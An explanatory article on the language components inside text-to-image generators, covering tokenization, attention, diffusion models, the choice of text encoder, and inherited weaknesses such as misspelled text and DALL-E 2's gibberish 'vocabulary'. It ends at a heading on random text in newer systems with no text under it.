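# Language models inside image generators: inherited weaknesses and how context changes what words mean

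## How a written prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana models and the image generator in ChatGPT. Each needs a component that handles language. In open systems, this is usually an existing model, originally trained for another purpose, that developers connect to an image-generating network.

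Given the prompt "a pool by a table", some systems draw a pool table, although most people would imagine water and a piece of furniture. An error like this may come from the language component, the part that draws, or what passes between them. Finding the cause requires knowing what each part does with the words.

### Tokens and embeddings

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common short words such as "pool" and "table" usually get one token each. Longer or rarer words often get several, and so do some ordinary words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cube", which becomes "cu" and "be". The paper estimates that the tokenizer of T5, a Google language model that many image generators use, splits about 32% of the words in a large set of photograph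 captions.

Each token then receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The CLIP encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models uses 768 numbers per token, and the largest T5 uses 4,096. At this point "pool" has the same embedding in every prompt, whether it is about swimming or billiards.

The text encoder passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer the tokens exchange information, so the output for "pool" depends partly on its neighbours. This output is called a contextual embedding, and it also carries information about the token's position in the prompt. Spingarn and colleagues tried to guess the position of each of 230,000 caption tokens from its embedding alone, and they got most of them exactly right in all three encoders they examined.

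### Attention

The exchange between tokens happens through a calculation known as attention. From each token's embedding the layer computes three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied number by number with the key of another and summed, gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The scores become weights, and the token's new content is the weighted average of the values. In one line:

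Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns each score s into eˢ divided by the sum of all such terms, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

A simplified two-word example shows the effect. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first for "water" and the second for "furniture or games". Let "pool" be (2, 1), since it can also mean the game, and let "table" be (0, 2). For simplicity, let each word's query, key and value all equal its embedding.

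For "pool", the score with itself is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 and the score with "table" is 2×0 + 1×2 = 2. Dividing by √2 gives 3.54 and 1.41, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.89 and 0.11. The new embedding for "pool" is 0.89 × (2, 1) + 0.11 × (0, 2), or about (1.79, 1.11), so its water value has fallen and its furniture value has risen. The same calculation for "table" gives weights of 0.20 on "pool" and 0.80 on itself, and a new embedding of about (0.39, 1.80).

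Real encoders add this result to the old embedding instead of replacing it, run many such calculations in parallel, and repeat the process across a dozen or more layers. Their numbers also don't have labels like "water". But the principle is the same, and it lets one word in a prompt change what another contributes to the picture.

### Reading direction

In the example, each word drew on the other, but not every encoder allows this. T5's encoder reads in both directions, so any token can take information from any other. CLIP's text encoder and chat-type models such as Google's Gemma read from left to right, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They enforce this by setting the weight on every later token to zero.

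Under that rule, "table" can't affect "pool" in "a pool by a table", because it comes later. The weight of "pool" on itself is therefore 1, and its vector stays at (2, 1). "Pool" can still affect "table", which becomes (0.39, 1.80) as before. In "a table by a pool", "pool" changes and "table" doesn't. A later word can change an earlier word's vector only in a T5-type encoder.

This restriction applies to individual embeddings, not to the prompt as a whole. A left-to-right encoder still produces an embedding for "table", and the last token's embedding can include information from everything before it. Some systems use that final embedding as a summary of the prompt (a "pooled" embedding) alongside the separate token embeddings. The image model also receives all the embeddings together and may combine them.

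### From noise to a picture

Most open image models work by diffusion. In training, developers add known amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone and applies the network repeatedly. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. With the same software, settings and prompt, reusing a seed should reproduce the picture, and changing the seed gives another attempt.

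Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, made by the German company Black Forest Labs, use a version with fairly simple mathematics. A clean picture x₀ and noise ε mix according to

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network estimates v = ε − x₀, the direction that leads from picture to noise. Generation goes the other way, a small step Δt at a time: the new x is the old x minus Δt × v. Twenty to fifty steps are common, though FLUX.1 Schnell, a version built for speed, needs four or fewer. Broad shapes tend to settle in the early steps and fine texture in the last. In many systems x is a compressed grid instead of actual pixels, and a separate decoder expands it at the end.

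The prompt enters at every step, again through attention. The query comes from a region of the unfinished picture, while the keys and values come from the text tokens. Suppose a region has the query (2, 0), meaning that it already looks somewhat like water. The formula compares this query with the two contextual embeddings from the example, (1.79, 1.11) for "pool" and (0.39, 1.80) for "table", and gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The region then receives their weighted sum, about (1.62, 1.19). The furniture meaning that "pool" picked up in the encoder therefore also affects the part of the picture where the water should be.

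Many systems also amplify the prompt's influence. They run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

v = v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty)

A larger w ties the picture more closely to the text embeddings, including any mistakes in them.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The network that removes the noise comes in two main designs. Older systems, including Imagen and the Stable Diffusion models before version 3, use a U-Net, which shrinks the picture grid through several resolutions and then expands it again, with shortcuts between stages of the same resolution. During this process, the network uses the text embeddings to update regions of the picture, but it does not change the embeddings.

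A diffusion transformer cuts the grid into patches and treats each patch as a token. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, picture tokens and text tokens then take part in the same attention calculation, and both change as they go through the layers. This matters for reading direction. Even if the encoder worked from left to right, "table" can alter "pool" later, inside the image model. (Not all diffusion transformers do this. NVIDIA's SANA keeps the older one-way arrangement, in which patches consult the text and the text stays put.)

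Spingarn and colleagues tested how much the image model can work out on its own. They replaced the normal text embeddings with versions that contain no information about the rest of the prompt. For each word, they collected unrelated sentences with that word in the same position, ran them through the encoder and averaged the results. The average roughly captures the word's general meaning and its place in the sentence. They then generated pictures from both kinds of embedding and used Gemma-3, a model that accepts images as input, to compare the pictures with a description. Gemma-3 could choose either picture or neither, and was not told which kind of embedding had produced each one.

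For three diffusion transformers (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein), the judge rated the picture from the stripped embeddings no worse than the one from the normal embeddings in about 65% or more of comparisons on most benchmarks. The normal embeddings still had an edge, with their pictures rated no worse in 70% to 90% of comparisons. When people compared samples of the pictures, they found no significant advantage for either method in about 60% of cases.

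When the U-Nets received stripped embeddings, however, the judge rated Stable Diffusion 2.1's images no worse than normal in only 0.2% of cases, and those of SDXL, its larger successor, in 4%. Those models are older and differ in other ways too, including their text encoders, so the researchers also compared the two designs on a synthetic benchmark with the same unchanged T5 encoder. The transformer scored 67.56% and the U-Net 26.27%. The design of the image model clearly makes a difference, but I would be wary of attributing the older models' whole collapse to it, because the U-Net in the matched test did so much better than they did.

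 The two tests used different prompts, so that comparison is a loose one.

A diffusion transformer may introduce or correct a misreading of the prompt independently of the encoder, so the encoder isn't necessarily the source of a fault in the picture. With a U-Net, the picture depends much more on the encoder's representation of the prompt.

### Three places for a language model

The text encoder is the first part of an image generator that can be a language model. Developers normally leave it unchanged while they train the image model. Encoders have grown a great deal. Spingarn and colleagues put CLIP at about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), T5 at about 11 billion and the Mistral model in FLUX.2 at about 24 billion.

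A language model can also rewrite the prompt before any of these steps. GPT-4 expanded short requests for OpenAI's DALL·E 3, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*. Microsoft applied this step to every DALL·E 3 request on Azure, its cloud service, and customers could not turn it off. OpenAI still uses the practice with newer models. According to its developer guide, the main chat model, for example GPT-5.5, automatically revises prompts for the image generation tool, and developers can find the new wording in a field named "revised_prompt". A user who types "a pool by a table" may therefore get an image generated from a much longer description that a language model wrote.

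Finally, the language model can generate the image itself. In an addendum to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT, unlike DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, which is how chat models write text. Such a system may have no separate text encoder to examine or replace.

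These arrangements can overlap, and recent products add a planning stage that does not clearly belong to any of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses reasoning and web search to turn a basic prompt into the final image. Google's Nano Banana 2 has adjustable thinking levels, with "Minimal" as the default (Kanchwala, *Google Nano Banana 2 AI Tool Unveiled*, 2026).

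| System | Language component | Reading direction | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | CLIP | Left to right | U-Net |
| Imagen | T5 | Both directions | U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5 and two CLIP encoders | Both kinds | Diffusion transformer |
| FLUX.1 | T5, with a CLIP summary | Both kinds | Diffusion transformer |
| SANA | Gemma 2 | Left to right | Diffusion transformer |
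| FLUX.2 | Mistral, or Qwen3 in the Klein versions | Left to right | Diffusion transformer |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Left to right | Diffusion transformer |
| Nano Banana line | Gemini | Not specified | Not specified |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The last two rows need explanation. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the models as "built on Gemini", Google's general-purpose model family. This could mean either that Gemini produces the picture itself or that it guides a separate diffusion model.

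ChatGPT Images 2.6 is OpenAI's current image model. Press reports date it to 4 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the date for the two versions available to developers, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.6 Flare. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a system card for "ChatGPT Images 2.6". The changelog also lists an adjustable "complexity" setting. This controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

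OpenAI has said less about how its recent image models work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that the company declined to say whether Images 2.0 used diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid. Its research lead, Boyuan Chen, confirmed only that the architecture was "revamped from scratch", according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data in general terms and names neither an architecture nor a text encoder. Applying the 2025 description of GPT-4o to Images 2.6 would therefore be a guess. Outside researchers can change the prompt in these products and examine the resulting images, but they cannot swap the encoder or edit an embedding, so experiments of that kind use open models.

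## In what sense the language component is autocomplete

A phone's autocomplete guesses the next word from the words before it. Developers train most large language models on the same task, with tokens instead of whole words and internet text instead of messages. Whether the language component of an image generator is a kind of autocomplete depends on its training and its role in the generator.

### Predicting the next token

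At each position in a training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the sum of −ln P over all positions.

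Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "a pool" a model gives "table" a probability of 0.20 and "by" 0.05. After "a pool by" it gives "a" 0.30, and after "a pool by a" it gives "table" 0.01. The continuation "by a table" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.00015, over a thousand times less than the 0.20 for "table". Part of the gap comes from length, since each extra word multiplies the result by a number below 1. If a training text contains "a pool by a table", its last word adds −ln 0.01 = 4.61 to the loss, compared with 1.61 for "table" straight after "a pool". Training lowers the total loss over an enormous amount of text, so common phrases shape the model more than rare ones.

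Gemma, Mistral and the other chat-type encoders, which researchers call decoder-only models, read from left to right because they are trained to predict the next token. If later tokens could influence a prediction, the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

### Filling gaps and matching captions

T5 learned a related task, restoring short stretches of text, called spans, that its developers had removed. For example, "a pool by a table in the garden" might become "a (gap 1) by a table (gap 2) garden", with "pool" and "in the" as the answers. The model learns to maximise P(missing text | remaining text), and it can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

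T5 has an encoder, which turns the incomplete text into embeddings, and a decoder, which writes the missing words from them. Image generators keep only the encoder. (In the largest T5, the encoder has about 4.7 billion of the model's 11 billion parameters.) The encoder has therefore never written text itself, although its training depended on how well the decoder wrote the missing words.

Unlike these models, OpenAI's CLIP learned to match captions with images rather than predict a missing or following word. Its text encoder and image encoder each produce one summary embedding, and the similarity between the two embeddings is the score for that caption and image. For each caption in a training batch, softmax turns its scores with all the images in the batch into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct image. The same procedure is applied to each image and all the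 captions.

CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, like an autocomplete model, but it was trained to match captions with images. Suppose the caption "a pool by a table" scores 3 with the right photograph, 2 with a photograph of a billiard table and 0 with one of a dog. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training will push the first two scores apart, but only because the batch happened to include the billiard table. If the other photographs were all of dogs, CLIP could pick the right one without separating the two meanings of "pool".

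### The first DALL-E

In the first DALL-E, the generator itself was autocomplete. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) used a network to compress a 256 × 256 pixel picture into a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens. Each of these 1,024 tokens has one of 8,192 values, so a picture becomes a kind of text with its own vocabulary. They then placed up to 256 caption tokens before the image tokens and trained a single 12-billion-parameter model on 250 million captioned pictures to predict the whole sequence.

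To draw a picture, the model treats the prompt as the start of a sequence and continues it with image tokens. In the notation of *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021), it draws each image token zᵢ from

P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, c₁, …, c_N)

where c₁ to c_N are the tokens of the prompt. This is the next-token formula with pieces of picture in place of words. The model practised on the captions too, but Ramesh and colleagues gave the loss on text a weight of 1/8 and the loss on images 7/8.

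Most of the published samples depended on CLIP as well as on next-token prediction. For these, the team generated 512 candidates per caption and used CLIP to rank them by how well they matched it.

The survey *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) describes some later generators that also predict image tokens one by one but read the prompt with a dedicated text encoder. The part of these generators that draws the image works like autocomplete, whether or not the encoder was trained to predict the next token.

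### Likely text and correct text

Next-token training rewards likely text, which causes errors when the correct answer is unlikely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with tasks that have only one right answer. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The same rule decodes every message, so the probability of the decoded sentence shouldn't affect accuracy.

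The test used three sets of sentences. The likely set was 100 sentences from a news site. A language model produced a less likely set by replacing some of the words with improbable but grammatical ones of the same length. Shuffling the words of those sentences gave a third, very unlikely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

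P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every output except the right one, and the second factor would then have no effect. But a trained model's estimates are imprecise. Suppose the right word is "chanted" and the model estimates the first factor as 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.4 for "changed". If "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence, its relative score is 0.4 × 20 = 8, compared with 0.6 for "chanted", so the model favors "changed". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this substitution in a sentence about names that were "chanted for security reasons".

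The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and reports an effect of output probability on nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly in 97% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence and in 53% when it wasn't. On swapping each article with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely answers and 2% for unlikely ones. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 or 13, which are common online, and under 3% with any other shift.

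The team claimed only that some examples are harder for these models than others, and mostly used plain instructions without asking for intermediate steps. They also noted that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show a similar sensitivity. If so, training T5 to fill gaps in text would not protect it.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but the gap returned when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For example, when every word began with "i", the model was worse at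 sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, as with acronyms from first letters (100%) and from second letters (99.9%), the model used far more tokens on the rare version.

Those percentages date from September 2024 and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of current models. Later evidence is less direct. In *CipherBank* (2025), a decoding benchmark that includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all the models made many errors on names in two of the ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a preference for likely text could produce such errors, but *CipherBank* attributes them to weak symbolic reasoning. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which shift had produced them.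 No shift was more plausible than another, yet each model favoured its own set of shifts. Small models therefore still prefer certain answers, although this experiment didn't measure how often that preference leads to mistakes.

These results apply most directly to a language model that rewrites a prompt, because it produces text. A text encoder runs once and writes no text that could drift towards a more likely sentence. The closest comparison for an encoder is the effect of input probability, and McCoy and colleagues found little or no such effect on most tasks. The cipher results therefore don't show that an encoder must turn "a pool by a table" into a pool table.

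### Autocomplete models as encoders

Next-token training can still affect the embeddings an encoder produces. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding*, Ma, Zong and colleagues (2024) connected the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, a decoder-only model from Meta, to a diffusion transformer, and did the same with a smaller T5. LLaMA3-8B worked worse as an encoder, although it was much better at understanding text.

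The researchers suspected two causes. The first was that an embedding useful for predicting what comes next may be poor at representing what is already there. When they gave LLaMA3 an image description as ordinary input, it continued with unrelated text, while T5 repeated the description. The second was that LLaMA3 reads from left to right, so a late word influences few other embeddings. The LLaMA3 generator did handle descriptions worse when they came late in the prompt, while position made little difference with T5.

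To repair the encoding, Ma and colleagues added a "refiner" between the language model and the image model. It has two layers in which every token can take information from every other. They fed it embeddings from the language model's third-to-last block and trained it along with the image model. The scores below are averages for colour, shape and texture on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts with several objects and properties.

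| Encoder | No refiner | Left-to-right refiner | Two-way refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 38.72 | 45.84 | 54.02 |
| Qwen1.5 | 38.11 | Not given | 53.81 |
| T5 | 48.82 | Not given | 49.52 |

The left-to-right refiner controls for the effect of adding trained layers, which by itself improved LLaMA3 by about 7 points. Letting the tokens exchange information in both directions added about 8 more. T5, whose tokens already do this, gained almost nothing. This is good evidence that left-to-right processing causes part of the weakness.

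The team also put an instruction before the prompt, telling the language model to describe colours, shapes and spatial relationships. This barely changed the score for the basic LLaMA3 (38.72 without the instruction, 38.47 with it), but raised it from 44.22 to 48.41 for a version further trained on instructions about images. An instruction can improve the embeddings even though the model never writes a reply, but apparently only if the model has learned to follow instructions.

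Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image generators with 12 encoders, keeping the U-Net design, the 46 million training pictures and the training procedure the same. GPT-4o scored how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the scoring changed a score by at most 0.003.

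The researchers also varied which layer supplied the embeddings. In the table, "all layers" means they brought every layer's embeddings to a similar scale and averaged them. Comparison prompts require comparing objects, such as one in which only the largest tomato should be red.

| Encoder | Embeddings from | All prompts | Comparison prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Last layer | 0.622 | 0.522 |
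| T5 | Last layer | 0.741 | 0.717 |
| T5 | All layers | 0.747 | 0.736 |
| Mistral | Last layer | 0.675 | 0.556 |
| Mistral | Layer 15 | 0.725 | 0.651 |
| Mistral | All layers | 0.769 | 0.716 |
| bge-Gemma2 | Last layer | 0.737 | 0.654 |
| bge-Gemma2 | All layers | 0.789 | 0.776 |

Mistral did worse than T5 with its last layer and better with all of them. On comparison prompts, averaging the layers closed almost the entire gap. The pictures improved accordingly: with the last layer several tomatoes came out red, and with all layers only the intended one did. (Neither version drew it larger than the rest.)

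Wang and colleagues think that the late layers of a decoder-only model specialise in predicting the next token, while the middle layers hold a more general representation of the text. That would also explain why averaging hardly helped T5. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because T5 and Mistral also differ in size, training text and reading direction.

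Other changes had mixed effects. Bge-Gemma2, a version of Gemma 2 trained further to produce embeddings for whole texts, beat the original when both used the last layer (0.737 against 0.710). The same kind of training appears to have hurt Qwen2, which fell from 0.683 to 0.482. Larger models did better overall, but not on every skill. A language model had lengthened the test prompts to resemble the training captions, so the scores may not apply to a prompt as short as "a pool by a table".

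### The inheritance argument

These experiments give some support to the idea that image generators inherit weaknesses from their language models. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Training shapes what the text encoder represents.
2. The image model receives the prompt only through that representation.
3. So whatever the encoder loses or distorts reaches the picture.

The argument is strictly valid for information that the encoder loses. The picture is a function G(E(p), s), where E(p) is the embeddings of prompt p and s is the seed. Two prompts with identical embeddings therefore produce the same picture whenever they share a seed, however good the image model is.

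Complete loss is probably rare. More often the embeddings contain the information in a form that is hard to use. The conclusion is then less certain, because the image model may rebuild the structure. In the experiment by Spingarn and colleagues, the diffusion transformers often did so even with embeddings that had no context. The refiner is further evidence that the information can survive, because it received only the finished embeddings from LLaMA3.

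The premise that the image model depends on the encoder also isn't true of every system. In the first DALL-E, one network both read the prompt and produced the image tokens, so there was no separate representation to pass on.

Another objection is that the same failure can have a different cause. Captions containing both "pool" and "table" probably describe photographs of billiard tables more often than photographs of gardens. An image model trained on these captioned photographs could learn to draw a pool table even if its encoder represented the prompt perfectly. A language model trained on similar text might make the same mistake independently. Finding the error in both models would then show that they learned from similar material, not that one passed it to the other.

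Wang and colleagues found that guidance strength, w in the earlier formula, can also change the score considerably, perhaps more than the choice of encoder does. They set it to 7.0 for every model to keep the comparison fair.

### Four tests of inheritance

An inherited weakness is a failure in the picture caused by the language component, so changing only that component changes the failure. Four kinds of test can help identify such a weakness.

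- The weakness appears in the language model alone. A researcher can ask the model in text what "a pool by a table" describes. A wrong answer makes inheritance plausible, but a right answer doesn't rule it out. LLaMA3 understood text better than T5 and still gave the image model less useful embeddings.

- The weakness appears in the embeddings. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from them, such as whether "pool" means water or a game. If a capable probe fails, the information is missing or hard to reach. If it succeeds, the image model may still not use what the probe found.

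- The weakness changes when only the encoder is swapped. This is the method of Wang and colleagues. The image model usually needs new training for each encoder, because it has to learn how to use different embeddings. The training procedure must therefore stay the same, and a difference in the pictures still doesn't reveal which property of the encoder caused it.

- The weakness disappears when the encoding is repaired. A repair can be as broad as the refiner or as narrow as patching, which replaces the embedding of one word. A narrow repair gives a clearer answer, because it leaves the image model and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

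The swap and the repair provide stronger evidence than the other tests because they change the language component and measure the effect on the picture. For the pool table, a researcher could replace the embedding of "pool" with one from a prompt about swimming and keep the same seed. If water appears, the original embedding was at least part of the problem. If the pool table stays, the image model may be the cause, but the researcher would also need to check the embedding of "table", which can carry the billiards meaning too.

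## Spelling and invented words

Misspelled text is the clearest known case of an inherited weakness. When prompted for a sign with the word "exquisite", an older image generator may draw convincing letters but misspell the word. Researchers have traced much of this problem to the text encoder by replacing it with one that receives words as individual letters.

### How tokenization hides letters

Suppose a user asks for a sign with the word "pool" on it. The tokenizer replaces the whole word with its number in the vocabulary, say 2,000. The encoder uses that number to look up an embedding, which is the starting point for all its later calculations. It never receives the separate letters p, o, o and l, yet the image model has to draw them in the right order.

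Training doesn't supply the letters directly either. The embedding for entry 2,000 depends on the words that appear near it, such as "swimming" and "water". If someone changed the entry's spelling to "zvek" everywhere but kept its number, the encoder would receive the same data, so it can learn the spelling only from indirect evidence. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) suggest possible sources, including typos, pronunciation guides and words written with dashes between the letters, but they didn't test which ones matter.

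Tokenizers split rare words into pieces, sometimes single letters, so the tokens for a rare word can contain more information about its spelling than those for a common word.

Liu and colleagues call these encoders "character-blind". As a character-aware alternative, they used ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads bytes, the numbers computers use to store text. It receives "pool" as 112, 111, 111, 108, so the double o appears as a repeated number. Reading bytes makes the sequence longer, which takes more computation.

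### Testing the encoder without pictures

Liu and colleagues first tested spelling in text alone. In their benchmark, WikiSpell, a model receives a word and must output its letters separated by spaces. They grouped words by how often they occur on the web and tested 1,000 from each group, counting only perfect answers. For the "fixed encoder" columns below, they left the encoder unchanged and trained the rest of the model to spell from its output, so the scores reflect the information about letters in the embeddings. They gave PaLM, a much larger Google language model, only 20 examples.

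| Word frequency | T5-XXL, fixed encoder | T5-XXL, all parts trained | ByT5-Base, fixed encoder | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 66% | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| 1–10% | 69% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| 10–20% | 73% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 20–30% | 68% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Bottom 50% | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

ByT5-Base spells far better than T5-XXL, though it has about 300 million parameters and T5-XXL has 11 billion. The best evidence that tokenization is responsible comes from extra spelling training, which raised T5's accuracy by 25 points on rare words but only 2 points on the most common words. About 87% of those common words are single tokens for T5, and a token that never appears in the spelling training can't benefit from it. Rare words are made of tokens they share with other words, so training on some words helps T5 spell others.

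PaLM's near-perfect scores show that a model can work out spelling without seeing letters. In 2022 this seemed to require more than 100 billion parameters, but smaller models have since improved. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that LLaMA3-8B could spell 94.41% of the single tokens in its test, while the similarly sized Amber-6.7B could spell 58.86%. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, 2026) supplied spelling more directly, by adding information about a token's first 16 bytes to its embedding. This improved models of 40 to 800 million parameters on both spelling and general benchmarks.

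### Swapping the encoder

Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap also appears in generated images by training five image generators on the same captioned images for the same number of steps, changing only the text encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one used T5-XXL together with a small ByT5. They then prompted each generator to draw a sign with a given word on it, four times for each of 500 words, and read the results with text-recognition software (OCR).

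The character-aware generators beat the T5 ones by more than 25 points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. Even the smaller ByT5 generator did so, with an encoder 43% smaller than T5-XXL's. The true gap may be wider. In a manual check of 128 pictures, the software never accepted a wrong word, but 34% of the ByT5-XXL pictures it rejected were correct, compared with 9% for T5-XXL.

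(The paper's conclusion cites improvements from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. It doesn't name the baseline, and the 19-point gain on common words is too small to be the comparison with the T5 generators.)

This swap test indicates that image generators inherit misspelling from their text encoders. ByT5 also differs from T5-XXL in its training data, which covered more than 100 languages and included roughly 70 times less English. That should have made it worse at English signs, so access to characters remains the most likely cause of its advantage. The combined encoder supports this explanation because it keeps T5-XXL and adds only a small component that processes bytes.

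Only the T5 generators replaced a word ending with a plausible alternative, spelled a word as it might sound ("Torondo" for "Toronto") or added letters that didn't belong. On 23 irregular verbs, they wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of pictures, turning "fought" into "fighted", while the character-aware generators never did. The T5 encoder evidently represented the verb's meaning and past tense, and the generator spelled the word from those.

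Dropped, repeated, merged and misshapen letters appeared with every encoder. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the image model, which has to shape and position the letters.

Repeated attempts helped separate the two causes. A new seed doesn't change the embeddings, so an error that appears with every seed probably comes from the encoder. The T5 generators got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures, and the ByT5 generators never did. T5-XXL misspelled "exquisite" in all 100 attempts.

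The ByT5 generators, which read only bytes, did worse on prompts that didn't ask for text. Human raters judged that images made with T5-XXL matched the prompt better in 60% of cases, and the ByT5 generators more often left out an object or a requested colour. The combined encoder reduced this difference to within the margin of error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, later changed the encoder without retraining the image model. They trained smaller T5 encoders to imitate T5-XXL's effect on FLUX.1-dev, an open model in the FLUX family. The model rendered 59.3% of the requested words correctly with T5-XXL, 42.4% with T5-Base and 12.0% with T5-Small. The score for requested colours fell much less, from 79.11 to 72.55. All of these encoders process tokens rather than individual letters, so the experiment doesn't test tokenization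 itself, but it shows that spelling depends on the encoder more than most other things a prompt specifies.

### Why nonsense produces definite pictures

Tokenization also explains why an invented word still produces a clear image. A tokenizer can split any string into pieces from its vocabulary, and every piece has an embedding with associations from training. The image model learned to turn whatever embeddings it receives into a coherent picture, and it can't indicate that a word doesn't exist.

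This behaviour led Daras and Dimakis (2022) to claim, in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, that DALL-E 2 had a secret vocabulary. They asked the system for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the gibberish in the subtitles as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced insects or other pests about half the time. A prompt that used the invented words to describe birds eating bugs sometimes produced that scene. They acknowledged that the method often failed and that reliable strings were hard to find.

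One conjecture was that CLIP, whose text embeddings guide DALL-E 2, places "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird". *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a Twitter user's suggestion that the tokenizer may split "apoploe" into "apo", "plo" and "e", and that the first two pieces might be common in the Latin names of birds. This would be consistent with the conjecture, since pieces associated with birds would move the string's embedding closer to "bird". Other users attributed the results to chance.

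Janelle Shane tried the method in *Reading tea leaves*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness. Text from a picture of tea leaves ("Te at Ecnge") produced images of cups of tea, tea plantations and a stork, though other text from tea leaves produced energy drinks or plates of food. Strings from pictures of breakfast-cereal marshmallows mostly produced images of food. But "cnlomeno", from a list of mammals, produced images of food in bowls and grand architecture.

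Shane then entered "wltlttf", a garbled string from an unrelated neural network, and DALL-E 2 also produced a clear, identifiable set of images for it. Clear images are therefore not evidence that DALL-E 2 had assigned a string a meaning. Shane still guessed that the gibberish wasn't entirely random, because some of it was a scrambled version of the prompt ("Commmals" for "common mammals"). She described her trials as not at all systematic.

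Daras told his critics that the words worked in easy prompts but not in hard ones, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Loose associations that other words can outweigh would behave this way. "Vocabulary" is a fair description if it means only that some strings reliably evoke certain things, but "language" is too strong. Neither side compared a large set of strings from DALL-E 2's pictures with an equally large random set, which would have shown whether the gibberish carried any extra information.

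### Random text in newer systems

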